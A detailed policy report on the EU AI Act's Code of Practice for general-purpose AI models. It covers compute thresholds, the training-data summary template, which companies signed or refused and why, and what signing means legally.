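Most of the numbers in the Code concern time, so they help the AI Office see whether a report is late but not decide whether a risk is too high. The main exception is the description of non-state attackers, which a security expert could use to test a company's defences. The Code has nothing comparable for biological weapons or loss of control.

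The drafters had reasons to avoid fixed limits. Samwald and colleagues describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a threshold based on today's tests could soon be useless. The Act's own figure of 10^25 FLOP illustrates this, since the chairs and vice-chairs were asking the Commission to reconsider it before the duties applied.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the AI Office has to judge each company's reasoning on its merits. It is free to disagree with a company, because Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's objectives that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. But it needs people who can challenge a leading developer's account of its own model. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommended better pay and faster recruitment for technical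 experts.

### How much was already industry practice

Companies complained during the drafting that the Code would impose new burdens, and CSET concluded that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the chapter, as it stood in the third draft, had precedents.

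"Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures" compares the draft Code's safety and security measures with public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies. The drafters had therefore largely built on ideas that several leading developers had already put in writing.

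The study does not show that the companies already met the requirements, and it was not designed to assess legal compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure without matching all of it, and a company may not do everything it describes. With five companies out of more than a dozen, many others may have published nothing on a given point. The drafters also changed the text after the third draft, so the results do not transfer exactly to the final ten commitments.

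CSET cites assessments of what companies actually did, which found that risk management was lacking at most, if not all, developers and that almost none had defined acceptable levels of risk. Another report it cites found that fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Much of the chapter had precedents at some companies, but few, if any, were likely to be doing all of it when the Code appeared.

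## The Commission's guidelines and the training-data summary template, July 2025

The Code describes what providers should do, but the Act's definitions determine which companies are providers and which models count. The Commission explained how it interprets those definitions in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code and 15 days before the duties began. On 24 July it published the template for the training-data summary.

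The three documents of that month differ in legal rank:

| Document | Subject | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | How providers can meet their duties | Voluntary |
| Guidelines | Which models and companies have duties | Not binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| Template | What the training-data summary must contain | Mandatory, because Article 53 requires providers to follow it |

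According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A provider could reject the Commission's reading and win in court, but it would risk a fine first.

Neither the guidelines nor the template appears to have changed since July 2025. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers the July 2025 text in 24 languages and no later version. The Commission had reserved the right to revise the template before enforcement began in August 2026, but late that month the French download page for its *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025) still had the original.

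### Which models count

The Act gives no test for the "significant generality" of a general-purpose model, and the Commission thought it impossible to list all the tasks such a model should be able to perform. The Commission therefore uses an indicative criterion, under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text.

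The Commission included the second part because a test based on compute alone would cover models that predict the weather or play chess. It gives most weight to language, since a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

The draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of its smaller example models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research.

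The criterion allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets it, since it generates text, but is not a general-purpose model. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

In another of the Commission's examples, a model that only generates songs from text prompts also falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Music Business Worldwide's *The EU AI Act's rules on AI content labeling and training* names Suno and Udio as the typical AI providers in the music business. If their models can do little except make music, the companies may not have to publish a training-data summary, even though musicians would probably be especially interested in reading one.

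### Working out the compute

An annex to the guidelines covers two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. A common estimate of the second kind for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

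Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model but below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk. If the model generates text, its provider has the duties in Article 53. Trained on 24 trillion tokens, the same model would just exceed 10^25 FLOP.

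The change from the draft matters for small models. By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Trained on two trillion tokens, it would have met the draft threshold but not the final one.

### Models with systemic risk

The European Commission estimated in an earlier Q&A that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the compute before they start such a run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should give the figure to two significant digits in their notification and explain how they calculated it.

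Providers whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP have to keep counting training compute, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model later trained it on another nine trillion tokens, the total would pass that threshold and the provider would have to notify the Commission.

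A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk can support its case with actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The additional duties continue to apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments.

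The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons for it.

### Becoming the provider of someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune, or further train, a model that another company developed. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

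A third of the 70-billion-parameter model's original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on five trillion more tokens. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of contracts would use about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth as much. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

A company that does meet it has to document only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

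The test requires the modifier to know how much compute the original model took to train. If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate this, the guidelines instead use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other, a third of the relevant threshold in each case. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this substitute is 63 times lower than the threshold based on the model's actual compute, and a company would reach it by training on about 80 billion tokens.

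This situation could be common, because companies building on a model don't receive its training compute or the amount of its training data through the Code's Model Documentation Form. If a provider follows the Code and publishes nothing more, its customers may therefore have to use the stricter test.

A company can also become a provider without changing a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model on the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. That company would have to describe training it did not carry out, possibly without the developer's help.

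### Where compute is a poor proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to come with greater capabilities, and that more capable models may pose greater risks. These links are only tendencies, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold may miss some of them. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, even though longer reasoning can improve the result.

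The threshold can also wrongly include models, which is why the Code's chairs and vice-chairs wanted it updated. A model just above 10^25 FLOP might have been among the best when legislators chose the number but not two years later, and its provider would still have to argue that it should not be classified as a model with systemic risk.

Compute works least well as a criterion for modifications. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can take very little training, but could change its risks more than training on five trillion tokens of ordinary text would. The guidelines leave room to treat such a modifier as a provider, because the test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third of the original model's training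 compute, so few modifiers below that threshold would expect to be treated as providers.

Even so, a company can calculate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test for capabilities. That makes compute a reasonable first filter, provided the Commission updates the threshold and uses its power to designate models that the filter misses.

### The conditions for open-source models

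The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from the two documentation duties in Article 53. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. It must also let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines give examples of licence terms that fail this test:

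- permission only for research or non-commercial use
- a ban on passing the model on
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a separate licence for particular commercial uses

The provider may require others to credit it or to share modified versions under the same terms. It may also restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

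The model must also be free in a broad sense. A provider loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there. It also loses the exemption if users must buy support to make the model work, or must hand over personal data for any purpose other than security. The Commission does not list selling optional services as a problem.

These conditions are strict enough to exclude many models that people loosely call open. A provider would lose the exemption entirely over a licence clause that affects only a few very large companies.

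The Commission explains that the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary because people can download a model's weights without learning much about the data used to train it.

### What goes into the training-data summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the summary as a way to help people exercise their rights. Besides copyright holders, it mentions people whose personal data a company may have used, researchers, and businesses that want to know how diverse a model's training data is. The template has three sections, the second of which covers the data sources one by one:

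| Part of the template | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider and model, types of content, amount of data in broad ranges, languages, date of the newest data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders and for which types of media; names of other private datasets only if they are publicly known |
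| 2.3 Web crawling | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of websites, and a list of the top domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books or answers written by people |
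| 3. Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |

The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. It does not have to cover material that a model only looks up while answering, such as a news article it finds through a search engine, unless the model also learns from it.

Providers must publish the summary by the time they release the model, on their website and wherever else they distribute the model publicly. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps in the summary if they cannot reasonably recover the information, but they must justify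 them.

### The list of web domains

In the domain list, a provider names the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it collected from each. A small or medium-sized company names the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

A large company that used content from two million domains would list 200,000 of them, while a small company would list 1,000. The fixed limit reduces the number a small company must list only if it crawls more than 20,000 domains, because below that 5% is the lower figure.

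Because the ranking depends on the amount of content, the list will favour large websites. A novelist's own site with a few short stories will rarely appear on it, even if the provider copied every page. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

The list also excludes websites in datasets that others have compiled, such as Common Crawl, which offers free copies of a large part of the web. A company that trains on such a dataset instead of running its own crawler names it under public datasets and does not have to list its domains. Rightsholders would have to search the dataset themselves.

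### What trade secrecy keeps out

Article 53 requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", but a recital also directs the Commission to protect trade secrets. The Commission decided that providers do not have to name the individual books, songs or articles they used, because it considered that a list of works would no longer be a summary.

Providers also keep their mix of sources secret. The template's middle range for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example would fall under "more than 10 trillion", with no breakdown by source.

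Licensed data gets the most protection. The Commission reasons that rightsholders who signed a licence already know about it, but an author whose publisher signed may not. A provider can leave an unpublicised private dataset from another source unnamed if the general description the template requires covers its use.

Even a public dataset can remain unnamed unless it is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. A company that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name a dataset of 200 billion tokens, which could hold two million books of 100,000 tokens each.

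### What the published summaries contain

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026. They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They then searched more widely and found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as one.

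The researchers broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives its contact details. They scored each check as a full point, half a point or zero, and gave important checks more weight. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
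|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Most of the faults in the four actual summaries look easy to fix. Hugging Face put information about synthetic data in the wrong field, and SpeakLeash referred readers to other documents for details of its public datasets. The Phi-4 document was much worse. Where the template calls for information about data sources, it instead stated that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

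The scores are only a rough guide. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the result, so there were no independent scores to compare. The paper describes the overall figures as averages of the section scores, but Bielik's section scores for usefulness average about 83%, not the reported 71%. Five documents are also too few to show what is typical.

A summary can score highly and still reveal little. Bria received full marks for transparency in every section on data sources, but it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than a ticked box. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) therefore overstates its findings when it says that every summary except the Phi-4 document clearly meets the Act's requirements. Its method measures how well a provider filled in the template,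 but the AI Office has to decide whether the provider complied.

The study does show that small teams can complete the template, which weakens any claim that it is too difficult for the largest developers. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

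### Whether rightsholders can use them

A news publisher with a large website could use a good summary to find its domain on the list, compare the crawler's name and dates with its own server records, and check whether the provider claims to respect the kind of opt-out the publisher used. If the records showed that the crawler visited after the publisher opted out, the publisher would have grounds for a complaint under the Code or a letter from its lawyers.

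A songwriter whose music is on a streaming service would learn much less. The summary might list the service's domain, but would not show which songs the company copied. The AI Office will not find out for her, since the Act does not require it to check individual works. In a dispute such as Like Company's case against Google, a summary could support the suspicion that a company used someone's work, but would rarely prove it.

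Rightsholders also have to find the summary before they can use it. The Act does not specify one place for publication, so Blankvoort and colleagues searched model repositories, legal pages and technical papers. They recommend that the AI Office host all summaries on a central portal, with an online form for providers and clearer instructions for each field. The Commission had already planned to turn the template into an online form, but that would not add the missing works or domains.

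## Who signed, who refused and why

Euronews reported that 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21 companies plus xAI, but it still included every large developer that had originally signed.

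### The list of signatories

The European Commission publishes the signatories' names on its website. The table compares its lists from August 2025, April 2026 and September 2026.

| Status in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| On the list since August 2025 (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
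| Joined later (3) | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA by April 2026, AI Studio Delta by August 2026 |
| No longer on the list (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa (apparently the former Re-AuditIA), Virtuo Turing |
| Safety and Security chapter only (1) | xAI |

The eight companies that disappeared from the list between April and 1 August 2026 were all small, and the European Commission gave no reason. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but a missing name does not prove a withdrawal, because the Commission lists only companies that agree to be listed. According to the Commission, a "potential future provider" can also sign. Some of the eight may have signed without having a model and left before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. This is conjecture, though it would fit the timing.

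Not every company on the list signed all three chapters. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha planned to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. The company had moved away from developing frontier models. The Commission lists it without noting the omission, presumably because the systemic risk chapter does not apply to it.

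The list also does not show which signatories have a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives three examples from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* adds Meta's Llama. xAI's choice of chapter suggests that it expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to it too. If the estimate of 11 providers with systemic-risk models worldwide in August 2025 was right and included Meta, at most ten of the 27 signatories had one at that time, and the Code's longest chapter did not apply to the other 17 or more.

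The number may have grown since. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* mentions that Mistral has released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. If Large 4 uses all its parameters for every token, training it on about 1.7 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. But many models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

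### Why companies signed

OpenAI announced its decision to sign shortly after the Code came out. It saw the Code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. OpenAI also called for compliance to be "as simple and streamlined as possible" for European start-ups. A year later, just before enforcement began, it explained how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

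Anthropic was the most positive about the Code. It said in July 2025 that the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long supported. Anthropic already had a safety framework of the kind the Code requires, so signing meant fewer changes for it than for a company without one.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Mistral signed although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

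Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google had raised much the same objections during the drafting.

### xAI's single chapter and Meta's refusal

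xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. It called the copyright provisions overreach. As a result, xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two shorter ones.

Rejecting the Transparency chapter saves xAI little work, because Article 53 still requires technical documentation. A developer might more plausibly want to avoid some of the Copyright chapter's commitments, such as following opt-out protocols that nobody has chosen yet. xAI has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

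Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, who wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that want to build on it. He referred to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked for a delay. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes the post at length, but none of the quoted passages names a specific measure.

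### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

The rule on external evaluators is probably Meta's best example of the Code going beyond the Act. Recital 114 of the Act treats internal and independent external testing as alternatives, whereas the Code makes external testing the norm. Supporters can point out that Article 55 demands state-of-the-art methods and that a company about to launch a product is a poor judge of its dangers. These are good reasons for external testing, but they do not show that the Act requires it.

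Meta could also object to the commitment to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The drafters have the better argument, since Article 55 deals specifically with models that pose systemic risk and many safeguards are only possible during training. Still, the two articles do conflict, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

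Meta's case is weaker on reporting. Signatories must submit their Frameworks and Model Reports unprompted, while Article 53 requires documentation only on request. But under Article 56, the AI Office must aim for regular reports from participants in a code, so the legislators clearly expected more than answers to requests. The deadlines for incident reports are also easy to defend. The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the Code reduces legal uncertainty by specifying a number of days.

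Kaplan had a point about external testing and the copyright complaints system, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration. Most of the disputed measures specify how to meet a duty already in the Act.

His complaint about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so a signatory that skipped one of the additional measures could face scrutiny from the Commission over something the law may not require. A company that has not signed can defend itself under the Act alone, but the Act is vaguer than the Code. The Commission also expects non-signatories such as Meta to explain how their measures ensure compliance, for instance by comparing them with the Code.

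### What Meta does instead

Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and has its own safety framework. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, overlaps with much of the Safety and Security chapter:

| Subject | The Code | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
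| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months | At least annually |
| External testing | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Involves external experts "where appropriate" |
| Reports on models | Full report to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary | Public report on each frontier release, with redactions |
| Incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | Reports critical incidents "as appropriate" |
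| Responsibility | The executive who monitors risks must not be in charge of research or products | The Chief AI Officer supervises the director responsible for risk and approves releases |

Meta's framework goes further than the Code on publication. Meta also plans to protect employees from retaliation if they report in good faith that the company has broken its own rules, a firmer promise than the Code requires.

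The main differences concern outside control. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave the decision to Meta, and the company can rewrite its framework without explaining the change to a regulator. An internal governance team reviews Meta's risk management, but one executive both oversees the risk assessments and can approve the release. The AI Office might not consider this independent enough.

The gap matters more now that Meta claims to have caught up with its competitors. On 12 October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, although it published no benchmark results. The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, as *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) explained. A month later, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026)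 described Meta's duties as depending on whether it publishes the weights, which is true only for models without systemic risk. If Meta is right about Muse Wonder, the model has the high-impact capabilities that the Act associates with systemic risk, and publishing its weights would not exempt Meta from anything in Articles 53 and 55. Meta has since decided to keep the model proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie.

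Meta did sign the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026. Like the general-purpose code, it supports binding duties under the Act. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the signing as a continuation of the labelling Meta announced in February 2024, but warns against too many different labels and more regulatory complexity. Two months later, Meta and xAI joined four other companies in the voluntary US accord, which focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta was thus willing to accept outside scrutiny in principle, but in a pact that no regulator can enforce.

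### The absence of Chinese developers

No Chinese company appears on any of the Commission's lists from August 2025 to September 2026. Zhipu and others signed the Seoul text and 17 companies signed the Chinese one, so Chinese companies' absence from the lists does not reflect a general dislike of voluntary commitments.

None of the main Chinese developers seems to have explained its absence publicly. The most detailed discussion of Chinese companies' absence concerns the labelling code, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) found only one Chinese-owned company among them, Lenovo. According to the article, signing could help Chinese developers in Europe but might lead the Chinese government to restrict exports of their most advanced model weights, while staying out means higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules.

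The same reasoning could apply to the general-purpose Code, and the type of model probably matters too. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If such a model qualifies as open-source and poses no systemic risk, its provider is already exempt from the duties that the Transparency chapter covers, so signing would help only with copyright. A developer with a more capable model would have more to gain from signing, but would also have to give a European regulator detailed reports on its safety tests and security.

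European demand for these models is growing regardless. Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, and that brief US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 made European companies more wary of relying on American suppliers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission also sent its August 2026 information requests to Chinese companies, which it has not named.

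In October 2026, TechCentral.ie still described Meta as having refused the Code. There is no public sign that Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer had changed position by December.

### What each choice costs

A company that signs the Code knows what the AI Office will look for. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories more predictability and less administrative work. Signatories also take part in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the taskforce met for the fourth time in July 2026 to discuss monitoring after release and information about web crawlers. In return, signatories commit to some measures that the Act may not require.

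A company that refuses to sign can choose its own methods and contest any measure it considers excessive. But it must explain those methods to the AI Office, may receive more requests for information, and has no seat on the taskforce. Signing only one chapter, as xAI did, combines both positions. This makes sense for a company that objects strongly to a particular chapter, but it must then prepare two kinds of evidence.

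The AI Act's binding rules probably explain much of the support for the Code. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the Code but did not sign Canada's, which offered no easier way to comply with a law, so companies lost little by ignoring it. The comparison is imperfect because the EU is also a much larger market and gave these companies a say in the drafting.

Meta's refusal shows the limits of that incentive. A large company with its own lawyers and safety teams can make a separate case to the regulator, and may prefer this to accepting a competitor's methods as the norm. A small provider would find it harder to make its own case, although it also has fewer duties to show it has met. The Commission could make refusal less attractive by examining non-signatories as closely as it said it would. If it does not, signatories will have reason to doubt that signing benefited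 them.

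## What signing the Code does in law

A provider that signs the Code can use it to show the AI Office that it meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. Signing has almost no other legal effect. The Code gives no presumption of conformity, and a provider that follows every measure in it could still break the Act. The Commission's enforcement policy gives signatories some practical advantages. In July 2026, legislators removed a power that could have given the Code more legal weight.

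### The adequacy assessments of August 2025

Article 56 originally required the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) dates their positive finding to 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began to apply. The Commission's opinion referred to a separate assessment by the Board, so the two bodies did not decide jointly.

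The Commission linked the Code's 12 commitments to duties in the Act, including technical documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. It also considered model evaluations, which the Code requires to be reproducible and to inform decisions about acceptable risk. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission concluded that the Code was adequate and contributed to the proper application of the Act, but left it open to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation.

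The Commission found that the Code covers the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, but it made no finding about any company. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) describes the Code itself as meeting those requirements, which only a provider can do. The Code was only 22 days old at the time of the finding, so there was no experience of whether its measures worked.

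The Code does not cover the training-data summary that Article 53 requires. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues that codes should address, but the Code leaves this to the Commission's template. A signatory that followed the Code fully but published no summary would still breach Article 53.

The AI Office had given the drafters legal advice, so it was assessing a text it had helped shape. The Board was a partial check, since it has one representative from each member state and the AI Office attends its meetings without a vote. But the AI Office also provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

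### Reliance, presumption and proof

People often confuse three legal ideas: relying on a code to demonstrate compliance, benefiting from a presumption of conformity, and having proof of compliance. Take the duty to protect a model with adequate cybersecurity. What a provider has to show depends on the route it chose:

| The provider follows | What it shows the AI Office | What the AI Office can do |
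|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | That it meets the standard | Must presume compliance with the duties the standard covers, unless it can show otherwise |
| The Code | That it carried out the Code's security measures | Accepts the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but presumes nothing |
| Its own methods | What it did and why that was adequate | Assesses the methods as well as the results |

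Suppose thieves steal the weights of Osprey, the invented model from the Safety and Security chapter, even though its provider carried out all the Code's security measures. The provider could present its records as evidence that its security was adequate. The AI Office might reply that the provider should have expected a more capable attacker, without first having to overcome a presumption. If the provider had followed a cited standard, the AI Office would first have to explain why the standard's measures were not enough.

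None of the three routes gives final proof of compliance. An authority can rebut even the presumption, and the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence". That wording still allows adherence to count as evidence, perhaps strong evidence. A signatory that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the law either, since it may have met the same duty in another way.

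### Enforcement and fines for signatories

The European Commission takes a signature to mean that the provider intends to adhere to the Code, and it focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they do. This focus is Commission policy, and the Act does not restrict the Commission to it. The Commission has the same powers over signatories as over other providers, and it could look beyond the Code if it suspected a breach of the law.

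The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. If a signatory sent an updated Model Report two months late, the Commission would have to show that it had also failed in a legal duty, such as assessing systemic risks. Sometimes a breach of the Code can be hard to separate from a breach of the Act. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a signatory that had agreed to report a cybersecurity breach within five days would struggle to explain why a 30-day delay was not undue.

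Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. The natural reading is that a provider that made a serious effort to keep its commitments should receive a lower fine. But the article does not guarantee a reduction, and a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have little claim to one.

### What non-signatories have to show

Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* reported that providers outside the Code would have to prove their compliance. That is correct, but signatories must also be able to demonstrate theirs. They can do so by pointing to measures the Commission has already found adequate as a set, while a non-signatory first has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are suitable.

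This extra step comes from the Act itself. Recital 117 presents "alternative adequate means" as an option for providers, but Articles 53 and 55 turn it into an obligation to demonstrate those means for the Commission to assess. A non-signatory that refused to show how it complies might therefore be in breach even if its safety work was excellent. But the Commission would normally have to prove that its security was inadequate before fining it for that infringement.

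The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that non-signatories might also face heightened scrutiny. Part of the reason is that signatories automatically send the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports, while the Office may have to ask other providers for equivalent documents. The Act does not prescribe heightened scrutiny as a penalty for refusing to sign.

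A non-signatory's measures must meet the duties in the Act, but they do not have to copy the Code. Meta, for example, could defend internal testing without independent evaluators if it could show that the results were reliable. Comparing its methods with the Code may be the easiest way to explain them, but a difference does not by itself prove a breach.

xAI relies on the Code for Article 55 and on other means for Article 53, a combination the Act does not clearly address. Article 56 allows providers without systemic-risk models to adhere to the Code for the Article 53 duties alone. It does not prohibit the reverse, and the Commission accepted xAI's signature.

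### Whether the Code is voluntary

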